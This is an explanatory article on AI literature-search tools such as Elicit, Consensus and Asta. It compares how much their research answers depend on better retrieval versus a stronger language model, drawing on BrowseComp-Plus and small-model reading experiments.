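# Does retrieval improve AI research support without a better language model?

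## What does a literature tool add to a language model?

An AI literature tool helps researchers find, read and summarise scientific papers. It usually combines a search system over a large collection of papers with a language model, a neural network trained on text to generate text. Examples include Semantic Scholar and Asta, both from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and the commercial products Elicit and Consensus.

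A language model can answer scientific questions without any search. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, and they retain some of the information in the training text. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. A literature tool adds a second source by finding relevant passages and placing them in the model's input before it answers. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Ai2 Scholar QA*, credit it to a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues. The retriever takes a query and returns ranked documents or passages, and the reader is the language model that answers from them.

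### From a question to a pile of passages

BioASQ is a test collection for which biomedical experts write questions and pick papers that answer them. One of the questions is whether astronauts have a higher risk of developing cancer, and the experts named two papers as enough to answer it. Elicit used this question in a July 2026 test of its own search. Scholar QA, which now runs inside Asta as "Generate a report", is a convenient system to try the question on because Singh and colleagues published its whole pipeline, the sequence of steps fixed in advance.

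First, a language model rewrites the question as keywords for a service that searches abstracts and as a paraphrase for a service that searches full text. It also converts any conditions ("since 2015") into filters. When Elicit had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite questions for Google Scholar, the astronaut question became "astronauts cancer risk space radiation". The question had not mentioned radiation, so the model supplied the likely cause from its parametric knowledge before the search began.

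The tool has to rewrite queries because keyword search services handle full sentences poorly. *OpenScholar* (2024), an open system of the same type, generates keywords for this reason. Researchers have also started writing longer queries. Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* found that 258,935 queries to Asta were seven times as long as traditional searches.

Scholar QA then runs the rewritten queries against the indexes, which as of 2025 covered more than 100 million abstracts and 11.7 million full-text papers. Ai2 had split the full texts into 285.6 million passages of at most 480 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. Scholar QA uses two scoring methods to select up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts.

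The older method matches words. BM25, the default scoring formula in Elastic's widely used search engine Elasticsearch, gives a document $D$ the following amount for each query word $q$ and adds the amounts up:

$$\text{IDF}(q)\cdot\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)},\qquad \text{IDF}(q)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $|D|$ is the document's length, $L$ is the average length, $N$ is the number of documents and $n$ is the number that contain the word. Rare words add more to the score than common ones. Engineers set the constants $k_1$, which controls how quickly repetitions stop adding to the score, and $b$, which controls how much a document's length lowers it.

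Suppose the collection holds three invented titles of six words each, and the query is "astronauts cancer risk". No word repeats within a title and all lengths are equal, so the fraction is 1 and a title's score is the sum of the IDF values of the query words it contains. "Cancer" occurs in one title and has an IDF of 0.98, while "astronauts" and "risk" each occur in two and have an IDF of 0.47.

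The newer method matches texts by meaning. A trained network converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, and none has a readable label. As a simplified example, suppose there are only two dimensions, "about cancer" and "about space travel", and the query is at (1, 1). A text's score is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the query's, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

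| Title | BM25 | Invented embedding | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer risk among astronauts after spaceflight | 1.92 | (0.9, 1.0) | 1.00 |
| Tumour incidence in former orbital crews | 0 | (1.0, 0.8) | 0.99 |
| Kidney stone risk in orbiting astronauts | 0.94 | (0.1, 1.0) | 0.77 |

BM25 misses the tumour paper because it shares no word with the query, but embedding search finds it. Word matching is useful for exact names, such as a gene or a dataset, where a text with a similar meaning is no substitute. Many tools therefore run both, which is called hybrid search. Scholar QA rescales the BM25 scores to run from 0 to 1, then weights them 0.4 and the embedding scores 0.6. With these weights, the first title scores 1.00, the kidney stone paper 0.66 and the tumour paper 0.60, so an irrelevant paper ranks above a relevant one.

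A reranker can correct mistakes like this. Scholar QA uses a cross-encoder, a network that takes the question and one passage together and outputs a single relevance score. The embedding network processed each passage before anyone asked the question, whereas the cross-encoder processes both texts together, so it has a better chance of distinguishing kidneys from tumours. It must run separately for every pair of question and passage, which is impractical for 285 million passages but easy for a few hundred. Scholar QA keeps the 50 highest-scoring passages. *OpenScholar* also adds citation counts to the scores at this point and keeps at most three passages per paper. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local-to-Global Sentence-Level Graph Reranking for Scientific Synthesis* that the generator can only work with what the reranker selects and organizes.

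### From passages to a cited answer

For each paper, the language model receives the surviving passages and the abstract, and copies out word for word the quotes that bear on the question. The system discards papers that yield nothing relevant. The model then drafts a list of themes for the report without consulting the quotes, and assigns each quote to a theme. Finally, it writes the sections in order. For each one, it is given the question, the quotes for that section and the sections already written, and is told to cite a source for every claim. A full report takes two and a half minutes on average.

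The finished report draws on both the extracted quotes and what the model learned in training. Singh and colleagues first restricted the model to the quotes, but when the search had brought back poor passages, the system discussed them and left the question unanswered. They then let the model write from what it had learned in training where quotes were lacking, under the label "LLM Memory". Asta now labels such text "(Model-Generated)", according to Ai2's *Getting Started Guide* (2026).

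A language model can draw on knowledge stored in its weights and on text supplied in its input. The knowledge in its weights stops at the end of training and carries no record of which paper a claim came from. Input text lasts for only one answer, but anyone can replace it without retraining the model, it can be as recent as last week, and an answer can cite it. The context window limits how much text the model can take in at once. Fifty passages of up to 480 tokens total at most 24,000 tokens, while the full-text index holds as many as 137 billion. The model also still relies on its weights to interpret the supplied text. For example, to use a sentence about standardised mortality ratios in former astronauts, it must already have learned what such a ratio is and why astronauts, who are fitter than most people, are an awkward comparison group.

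### How the four tools are built

Semantic Scholar is the closest of the four to a classic search engine, and it supplies data to the others. It is built around a citation graph, a database of which paper cites which. In *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (2023), Ai2 reported that the graph held over 200 million papers and 2.4 billion citation links. The product page, *Our Product*, lists filters by date, author and journal, alerts for new citations, personal recommendations, one-sentence summaries for nearly 60 million papers, and a way to ask questions about a single paper. Feldman's *Building a Better Search Engine for Semantic Scholar* describes a version that ranked results with Elasticsearch and then reranked them with decision trees, using no text-generating model for either step.

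Elicit uses language models much earlier. According to Elicit's *AI search for researchers*, embedding models rank all 138 million papers by similarity to the question, with citation count and recency as further signals, and language models then re-sort the top 1,000. Users can add screening questions in plain language. Elicit builds on this search with reports, a workflow for systematic reviews (studies that find, appraise and combine all research on a question by a method fixed in advance) and, since December 2025, a Research Agent. Unlike a pipeline, the agent makes its own plan, decides what to open, and can go beyond papers to regulatory filings, press releases and the wider web. Users can set its effort on a five-step slider, which controls how many sources it reads and how far it follows a lead.

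Consensus is designed for questions that can be answered with something like yes or no. *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries* (Tay, 2025), a university librarian's account, describes a hybrid search whose top 1,500 results are reranked by relevance, citations, recency and journal reputation, before a last pass orders the top 20. A "Consensus Meter" then shows what share of the retrieved papers answer yes, possibly, mixed or no. In one Deep Search, the tool's slowest mode, Tay counted 20 queries and 1,047 hits. Removing duplicates, papers without abstracts and weak matches left 573, and the report drew on 50. The collection has since grown to more than 250 million papers, according to the ZSR Library at Wake Forest University, some of them through agreements with publishers such as Wiley and Sage. OpenAI's *Consensus uses GPT‑5 and the Responses API to complete weeks of research* (2025)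 describes the set of agents for planning, searching, reading and analysis that the two most thorough modes have run on since October 2025.

In August 2025, Ai2 released Asta, which combined two earlier tools, Paper Finder and Scholar QA (Ai2, *Asta*, 2025). "Find papers" splits a query into several searches, follows citations from the results and explains why each paper is relevant. "Generate a report" uses the process described above, now with 12.4 million full-text papers and 108 million abstracts. "Analyze data" writes and runs Python code on a dataset that the user uploads. Wiggers (2026) reports in *Open-sourcing AstaBrief, the fast report-generation model in Asta* that in October 2026 Ai2 also released the model behind Asta's fast reports. Ai2's *AstaBrief-8B* is a small model, with 8 billion weights, trained specifically to turn a question and a set of retrieved excerpts into a cited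 report.

### Which functions need a language model?

Much of what these tools do needs no language model, and some of it needs no machine learning at all.

| What does the work | Functions |
|---|---|
| A database and arithmetic | Citation graph, filters by year or journal, alerts, reference export, BM25 |
| A trained network or classifier that outputs scores or lists of numbers | Embedding search, cross-encoder reranking, recommendations |
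| A language model | Summaries and reports, answers about a paper, plain-language screening, extraction of results into a table |

The rows overlap. A person can turn a question into keywords, but the newer tools use a language model to do it. Consensus offers filters for study design and sample size that look like ordinary database fields, but language models filled them in. The company told Cerebral Valley, a technology newsletter, that it extracts such details from its papers ahead of time and uses them in the ranking. If the model mislabels a trial, the trial drops out of the filtered results, and the mistake looks like a search failure. Conversely, Tay notes in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* that a simple lookup in the index can check that a cited paper exists without a language model, even though this seems to depend on the model's honesty.

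### Two hypotheses

On one view, a literature tool's value comes mostly from its search. Current models read well enough, on this view, and their answers go wrong mainly because the right paper never reached them. It was behind a paywall, used different words from the query or ranked too low. Elicit makes a similar argument, that a search which finds more of the relevant papers lets an agent base its answer on more complete evidence. If this is right, larger indexes, access to more full text and better ranking will keep improving the tools even if the language model stays the same. A modest model given the right papers should also be able to write an answer close to what a much stronger model would write.

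On the other view, the value comes mostly from the model. Search already finds most of what matters, and the hard part is knowing what to look for, noticing that two papers report on the same patients, or seeing that a trial does not support its own abstract. Christian Salem, a co-founder of Consensus, leans this way in OpenAI's account, saying, "The models keep getting better, the system grows with them". If this is right, a modest model will write a modest review even with perfect search, and a tool will improve mainly when its makers switch to a better model. Both companies' remarks are weak evidence, because Elicit sells access to its search and OpenAI sells the model.

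Whether a literature tool's value comes from its search or its language model matters partly because a library or a non-profit can extend an index or negotiate with publishers, whereas only a few companies can train a leading language model. It also matters for AI policy, because a stronger general model brings new abilities in every other field along with better literature reviews, and some people would like only the better reviews. Research help can improve without stronger general models if the value comes from search, but not if it comes from the model. The answer may well differ by task, since finding every trial of a drug requires different abilities from deciding how far to trust those trials.

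## How can the contribution of search be separated from that of the model?

Researchers can't tell from a literature tool's correct answer whether the search or the language model was responsible. To find out, they change one and keep the other fixed.

The simplest experiment runs the same model on the same questions with and without search. Researchers call the run without search closed-book. The difference between the two scores is what search added, and it varies with the model and the questions. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, gave several models the same search system. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents, search raised the score of Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, from 27.5% to 70.1%. OpenAI's far stronger GPT-6.1 Sol gained only 5 points, because it already answered 89.7% of the questions without searching. On 80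 much harder questions, search helped Sol more, adding 33 points to its score and 11 to Qwen's.

A crossed experiment tests every retriever with every model, which shows whether a better retriever helps all models equally. The experiment needs a fixed collection of documents because, on the live web, pages change, commercial search engines do not disclose how they rank results, and some pages may contain the test's answers.

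In oracle retrieval, researchers give the model the documents that contain the answer, so the remaining mistakes come from reading and reasoning. The score estimates how well the tool would do if its search never failed.

### Finding the evidence and reading it

Let $r$ be the chance that the tool finds the evidence a question needs, $a$ the model's accuracy when the tool has found it, and $b$ its accuracy when the tool has not. Then

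$$\text{accuracy} = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

The value of $b$ can be above zero because a model sometimes knows or guesses the answer. Suppose better search raises $r$ from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Reader | Accuracy at $r=0.4$ | Accuracy at $r=0.6$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ($a=0.9$, $b=0.1$) | 0.36 + 0.06 = 42% | 0.54 + 0.04 = 58% | 16 points |
| Weak ($a=0.3$, $b=0.1$) | 0.12 + 0.06 = 18% | 0.18 + 0.04 = 22% | 4 points |

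In general, raising $r$ by some amount adds that amount times $(a-b)$. Better search therefore helps most when the model reads well but knows little about the subject beforehand. Likewise, a better reader adds more when search is better. Replacing the weak reader with the strong one adds 24 points when $r$ is 0.4 and 36 points when it is 0.6. Because the two contributions multiply, no fixed percentage of a tool's accuracy can be attributed to its search.

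### BrowseComp-Plus

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, ran a crossed experiment and an oracle test on the same questions. They started from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that are hard to answer but easy to check. One of them asks for a country's date of independence, and one of its clues is that a former head of state shares a first name with a Disney character. The country is Vanuatu and the politician is Moana Carcasses. (He was actually prime minister, as Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues discovered when they checked the clues.)

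BrowseComp supplies questions and answers but no documents. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it look for web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking that the pages were enough to answer the question, and searching for more where they were not. This left 830 questions. To make the search difficult, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and added the pages that Google returned for those. The final collection holds 100,195 documents averaging 5,179 words. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of which contain the answer.

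Each model acted as a search agent, choosing its own queries and deciding when to stop. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. The retriever was either BM25 or Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding network with 8 billion weights. Each table cell gives the result with BM25 first, then with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. "Evidence found" is recall, the share of a question's evidence documents returned by any of the model's searches.

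| Model | Accuracy (%) | Evidence found (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.90 → 70.12 | 61.70 → 78.98 | 23.2 → 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.28 → 63.49 | 56.64 → 73.24 | 25.9 → 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.67 → 42.89 | 35.50 → 52.63 | 19.5 → 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.04 → 28.67 | 22.81 → 35.31 | 7.4 → 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.54 → 36.14 | 22.96 → 50.84 | 11.2 → 10.2 |
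| GPT-4.1 | 14.58 → 35.42 | 16.42 → 36.89 | 10.4 → 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.34 → 36.75 | 21.31 → 47.33 | 10.0 → 9.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49 → 10.36 | 3.12 → 7.80 | 0.9 → 0.9 |

The better retriever helped every model. Sonnet 4 gained the most (22 percentage points) and Qwen3-32B the least (7). Qwen3-32B started with low accuracy, and the formula predicts such a small gain for a model like that only if it reads badly. The oracle test shows that Qwen3-32B does not read badly.

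Under the formula, a small gain could also mean that $r$ barely rose. With the better retriever, Qwen3-32B found only 5 points more evidence, while Sonnet 4 found 26 points more.

Changing the model affected accuracy more than changing the retriever did. With BM25 as the retriever, accuracy ranged from 3.49% to 55.90% across models. However, this comparison depends on the choice of models and retrievers, and testing a wider range of retrievers might have narrowed the difference.

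Part of the improvement in search also came from training language models. The better retriever is an embedding network, which writes no text, but its developers built it on the Qwen3 family of language models, and its larger versions work better. When Chen and colleagues entered each question unchanged as a single query, the top five results contained 6.2% of the evidence documents for the version with 0.6 billion weights, 9.8% for 4 billion and 14.5% for 8 billion.

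### What happened when the models got the right documents

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B differed far more in finding evidence than in reading it. In the oracle test, GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 83.25%. Qwen3-32B lost 6 of those 10 points because the documents for 50 questions did not fit into its context window. With the better retriever, GPT-4.1 scored more than three times as high as Qwen3-32B.

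The formula gives a rough estimate of this if we assume that neither model ever answers correctly without the evidence ($b=0$) and that both read as well during a search as in the oracle test. Then $r = 0.354/0.935 = 0.38$ for GPT-4.1, which scored 35.42%, and $r = 0.104/0.833 = 0.12$ for Qwen3-32B, which scored 10.36%. If Qwen3-32B had found the evidence as often as GPT-4.1, it would have scored about 32%. If it had instead read as well as GPT-4.1 but searched as before, it would have scored 12%.

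Newer open models show the same pattern. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same questions. The three models scored 33% to 39% when they had to search with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and 90% to 95% when they were given the evidence. None of them is very small, and models with a few billion weights may do much worse with the text they are given.

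Setting $b$ to zero is convenient, but a closed-book run would often suggest a higher value. In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six models from 2026 four attempts at each BrowseComp-Plus question without any tools. On average, the models got 26.1% of the questions right at least once, and MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5%. The researchers then let the models search a version of the collection with all the evidence documents removed. The average fell to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's score fell to 8.0%. Searching without success seems to have kept the models from giving answers they could have given from memory. For a search agent, 6.2% is the better estimate of $b$, since the formula needs the accuracy after a failed search.

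Knowledge from training may still have helped models guess an answer when evidence was available to confirm it. To reduce its influence, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the preceding 90 days. Without search, every model answered fewer than 2% of them. With search, eleven models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with between 51% and 77% on the original BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of both sets (31% and 30%), so the new questions were probably not much harder to research.

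Chen and colleagues also checked the models' citations against the evidence documents. Precision is the share of cited documents that were evidence, and recall is the share of evidence documents that the answer cited. The BM25 figure again comes first in each cell.

| Model | Citation precision (%) | Citation recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86.7 → 91.8 | 51.0 → 56.2 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 → 83.4 | 51.3 → 62.3 |
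| GPT-4.1 | 37.0 → 58.5 | 16.1 → 28.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.9 → 20.0 | 2.6 → 6.6 |

Better search improved the citations of all four models, presumably because a model can only cite what it has found. The models also differed in how they cited. With the better retriever, o3's citations were more precise than GPT-5's, but o3 included citations in only 78% of its answers, compared with 98% for GPT-5.

### The model writes the queries

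Because a search agent writes its own queries, $r$ depends on the model as well as the search system. In a fixed pipeline with fixed queries, $r$ would measure the search system alone.

The Vanuatu question shows why. A word-for-word search returns pages about Disney films and heads of state. A model that comes up with the name Moana Carcasses can search for Vanuatu's independence and find the date at once. Much of the work of finding the evidence then happens inside the model, before the search. Fan and colleagues traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries relied on information the model had supplied itself, not on anything it had retrieved.

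When BM25 searched with the unchanged question as the query, the top 100 documents contained 4.7% of the evidence. GPT-5, using the same retriever and collection, made about 23 searches with five results each. It therefore saw at most 116 documents, but they contained 61.7% of the evidence. Qwen3-32B found 7.8% of the evidence with a better retriever, about half of the 14.5% it would have found by using the unchanged question. GPT-5 thus found about eight times as much evidence as Qwen3-32B, despite using the worse retriever.

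Adding a model's own reasoning to its queries can improve the search. Lu and colleagues took the reasoning that gpt-oss-20B had written before each query and added it to the query. The share of evidence found rose from 42.9% to 47.8% and accuracy from 32.9% to 36.1%, with slightly fewer searches and the same retriever.

The best retriever can also depend on the model. *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar experiment on scientific literature, with 1,200 questions and a collection of 200,000 papers. It tested DR Tulu, an open research agent from Ai2, with three retrievers. On questions whose answer was a single paper, DR Tulu scored 81.2% with BM25, but 63.0% and 49.3% with two embedding retrievers. DR Tulu tended to search with strings of keywords, which suit BM25 because it matches words. The questions may also have favoured BM25, since many of their clues came from the papers'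 own metadata, figures and tables. On open-ended questions that needed a range of related papers, one of the embedding retrievers scored slightly higher than BM25.

The makers of a literature tool therefore cannot choose a retriever from a ranking alone. They also have to test retrievers with the queries their own model writes.

### Searching better or searching more

Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question on average, despite instructions to use the search tool, while GPT-5 made more than 20. The performance gap between them could reflect skill or how much each model searched, and the main results cannot separate the two.

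OpenAI's open gpt-oss models help here because users can set how much the model reasons before it answers. The weights stay the same. Chen and colleagues obtained these results with Qwen3-Embedding-8B:

| Model and effort | Searches per question | Evidence found (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B, low | 1.9 | 17.37 | 13.37 |
| gpt-oss-20B, medium | 13.6 | 41.31 | 29.88 |
| gpt-oss-20B, high | 23.9 | 49.29 | 34.58 |
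| gpt-oss-120B, low | 2.2 | 22.50 | 24.94 |
| gpt-oss-120B, medium | 9.6 | 43.45 | 37.59 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high | 18.4 | 52.63 | 42.89 |

The smaller model more than doubled its accuracy without any change to its weights, and at medium effort it overtook the larger model at low effort. Some of the apparent advantage of a better model can therefore be gained by using more computation. The experiment does not show that the extra searches alone were responsible, because the effort setting also lengthens the model's reasoning about what it reads.

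Effort does not fully explain accuracy either. At high effort, the two models found nearly the same share of the evidence, but the larger one was 8 points more accurate. In the main results, the models that searched most also scored highest, but many searches do not guarantee a good score. When Hu and colleagues let commercial models search the live web for papers, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 15.6 searches per question and answered 38.0% correctly, while GPT-5 made 8.8 and answered 71.7% correctly.

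### Short previews and short answers

The 512-token previews limited the stronger models. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer was missing from the preview of every document that contained it. When Chen and colleagues let the models open whole documents, GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.42% to 43.61%. Qwen3-32B's rose only from 10.36% to 11.69%, since it opened a document for only about one question in four. The main results therefore understate how much better GPT-4.1 was at research than Qwen3-32B.

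The collection was also small, and the researchers had assembled it around the questions. As a check, they added more than 9 million general web pages. Qwen3-32B's accuracy with the embedding retriever fell from 10.36% to 7.11%. With BM25 it rose from 3.49% to 5.42%, probably because a larger collection gives better estimates of how rare each word is. Chen and colleagues point out that the ranking of the retrievers stayed the same, but the embedding retriever's lead over BM25 shrank from about 7 points to less than 2.

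For research support, the larger problem is the type of question. The date of Vanuatu's independence is a single fact that a page either contains or does not. The question of whether astronauts have a higher risk of cancer has several partial answers, from studies of different sizes and quality, which a good reader must weigh. The oracle score of 93% shows how well GPT-4.1 picks a fact out of a handful of pages, but it doesn't show how well the model would judge those studies.

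### Newer models and larger collections

BM25 turned out to be better than the 2025 results suggested. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) gave GPT-5 the same questions and documents but adjusted BM25's constants, let each search retrieve up to 1,000 documents, and added tools for browsing the results and reading documents. Accuracy rose to 74.6%, from 58.3% when Hsu, Yang and Lin regraded the original run. The new accuracy was slightly above GPT-5's original result with the embedding retriever.

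The constants mattered because the default values suit short passages. With the default $k_1$ of 0.9, a word that occurs ten times in a document of average length adds 1.7 times as much to the score as a word that occurs once. With the new value of 25, it adds 7.4 times as much, which helps separate a long document about Vanuatu from one that mentions it in passing. Hsu and colleagues also made BM25 correct fully for document length. In a test on 100 questions, these two changes alone raised accuracy from 64% to 82% with the same model, GPT-5.4.

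When a search retrieves 1,000 documents at a time, the evidence can be in the results without the model ever seeing it. GPT-5.5, the most accurate model in this experiment at 83.1%, had 94.7% of the evidence documents in its search results, but it saw excerpts from only 73.6% and opened or cited 58.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same share in its results (94.1%) but saw excerpts from only 58.2%, and its accuracy was 54.8%. The 28-point gap in accuracy is partly because GPT-5.5 was better at choosing which results to look at.

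By November 2026, the top scores on BrowseComp-Plus were close to the maximum. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, built a search system that ranks passages by meaning, reranks them, and shows the model only the most relevant snippet from each. The model can then request more of the surrounding text. GPT-5.4 scored 94.94% with this system, higher than GPT-4.1 had scored when given the right documents. The researchers also ran the same models on two much larger collections.

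| Collection | Questions | GPT-5.4 (%) | Qwen3.8-27B (%) | Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, 100,195 documents | 830 | 94.94 | 87.11 | 80.12 |
| Wikipedia, 6 million articles | 232 | 51.29 | 34.05 | 28.45 |
| ClimbMix, 553 million documents | 57 | 68.42 | 35.09 | 45.61 |

The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model came within 8 points of GPT-5.4 on the small collection but was 33 points behind on the largest. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the questions differ between the rows and the last row has only 57. Still, they fit the pattern in the earlier results, where models of different strength score alike when the evidence is easy to find and further apart when it is not.

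Each of the three models did better with an improved search system, without any change to the model itself. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.4 scored 84.70% with an older system and 10 points more with the new one, which used the same index of passages. Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, an open model trained for research tasks, answered 4.58% of the questions without tools, 62.61% with a plain embedding search and 80.12% with the full system. On ClimbMix, the same model scored 24.56% with the older system and 45.61% with the new one.

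Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also used ClimbMix for their tests, because its makers had assembled it without the questions in mind. GPT-6.1 Sol, a very strong model, missed 34 of their 423 questions when it had to search with BM25, but answered 32 of those 34 correctly when given the relevant documents. It may have overlooked or misread some of these documents in its earlier search results, and the test does not distinguish such cases from failed searches.

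One group of questions required the models to count or compare facts across many documents. On these questions, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B, another open model, retrieved support for slightly more of the necessary facts than Sol did (86% and 83%, against 80%). But they answered only 57% and 66% of the questions correctly, while Sol answered 94%. Sol also answered 87% correctly without searching, so its lead may come as much from what it already knew as from how well it read the documents.

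## Can a weak model use the right text when it is given it?

On BrowseComp-Plus, models answered 83% to 95% of the questions when given the right documents, but none of those models was very small. Small models are attractive because they are cheap and can run on a researcher's own computer. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested five small models, with 360 million to 8 billion weights, and concluded that models with up to 7 billion weights make poor use of retrieved text, even when it contains the answer.

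### Gains and losses from adding text

Pandey used 1,000 questions, half from HotpotQA and half from Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. Each model first answered without any text. Pandey called a question "known" to a model if this answer matched the reference answer exactly, and "unknown" otherwise. The models then answered again with passages from an embedding search of Wikipedia. The four smaller models also answered with an oracle passage, which contained the answer, at the top of the list, on the 756 questions for which Pandey found such a passage.

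| Correct answers (%) | 360M | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown questions, ordinary search | 0 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Unknown questions, oracle passage | 0 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Known questions, ordinary search | 0 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Known questions, oracle passage | 0 | 43.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |

Even with the oracle passage, the 7B model answered only 14.6% of the questions it had not known. It also lost 41.6% of the answers it had known. (The 360M model knew only 11 answers, so its last two figures mean little.)

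Whether adding text helps overall depends on how much the model already knew. If $p$ is the share of known questions, $G$ the gain on unknown questions and $L$ the loss on known ones, then

$$\text{net change} = (1-p)\,G - p\,L$$

The 7B model knew 18.5% of the answers, so the net change in percentage points works out as follows:

| Text supplied | Gained, $(1-p)\,G$ | Lost, $p\,L$ | Net change |
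|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 81.5% of 8.0, or 6.5 | 18.5% of 51.2, or 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Oracle passage | 81.5% of 14.6, or 11.9 | 18.5% of 41.6, or 7.7 | +4.2 |

With the same gains and losses, ordinary search would help if the model knew less than 13.5% of the answers. A small model probably knows less than that about the findings of individual papers, especially recent ones. Pandey's questions were about general knowledge, where a model has more correct answers to lose.

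The split also exaggerates both effects. Because the model starts at 100% on known questions and zero on unknown ones, any change to the prompt would probably have lowered the first score and raised the second. The instructions seem to matter little. When Pandey told the 3B model to use the passages only if they helped, it scored 12.5%, compared with 12.0% under the usual instructions and 19.5% without passages.

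### Did the passages support the answers?

Three features of the experiment may have made the small models look worse than they are, and the first is exact-match scoring. When the 3B model was asked when the Eiffel Tower was built, it replied that construction took place between 1887 and 1889, for the 1889 World's Fair. The scoring rule counted this as wrong because the reference answer was just "1889". Pandey estimated that a more lenient rule would raise the 7B model's score from 14.6% to about 21%.

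Pandey also stored each weight of the four smaller models in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which saves memory but can make a model less accurate. The fifth model, Llama-3.1-8B, ran at 16 bits. Its score on 200 questions still fell from 24.0% without text to 17.5% with the best of three search methods, so compression is probably not the main reason ordinary search lowered scores. But Pandey did not run the oracle test on this model, so the oracle results lack a similar check.

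The most serious doubt is whether the oracle passages answered the questions. Pandey searched a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia for passages that contained the words of the answer. The sampling did not depend on the questions, so the article that best answered a given question had roughly a one in fifty chance of being included. Yet Pandey found a matching passage for three quarters of the questions. Other articles can state the same fact, but many of these passages probably contained a word like "Denmark" or "1889" without answering the question. Some of the refusals, which made up 24% of the 7B model's failures, may therefore have been correct. Pandey found almost no change after removing the 15% of passages that seemed least relevant, but this is little reassurance if most of the remaining passages had the same problem.

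Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, propose a better criterion, calling a text sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 texts as sufficient or insufficient and compared these labels with a simple test of whether the text contains the answer's words. The two agreed in 81% of cases. Of the texts that contained the words, 13% were insufficient, and the share is likely to be higher in a small sample of Wikipedia.

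Small models do much better when the text clearly supports the answer. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a 50-word snippet from the passage behind each question. The model scored 51.5% by exact match, whereas the 1.5B model from the same family scored 10.0% on the unknown questions in Pandey's oracle test. The comparison is rough because the questions in the 2026 study were easier and the model may have known some of the answers.

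*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) ruled out such prior knowledge by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles with invented ones. The questions required models to find facts, calculate, draw inferences, or recognise that the text did not give the answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 76.9% correctly and two 7B models scored 66.4% and 75.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger commercial model, scored 92.3%.

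Much of the gap between Pandey's 14.6% and Qwen3-32B's 83% on BrowseComp-Plus therefore probably comes from the passages and the scoring. People had checked that the BrowseComp-Plus documents were enough to answer each question. Qwen3-32B is also a newer model trained to reason before answering. The results from *MemoReason* suggest that small and large models still differ, but by closer to 15 or 25 points than to 70 when the text is short and complete.

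### Distracting passages

A retriever rarely returns only the passage that a question needs. Repantis and colleagues added 19 other passages that BM25 had ranked highly for the question but that did not contain the answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B's exact-match score fell from 51.5% to 22.0%. To test whether the passages' content or the input's length caused the drop, the researchers replaced 15 of the 19 with equally long passages that BM25 had ranked much lower. The score rose only to 26.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain was clearer, at 9 points, on a looser measure that checks whether the right words appear anywhere in the model's answer.

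Passages that resemble the right one therefore do some harm themselves, but most of the loss came from either the number of passages or the four close competitors that remained. Exact match is also a strict measure. On the looser measure, 58% of the model's answers contained the right words with all 19 competitors present.

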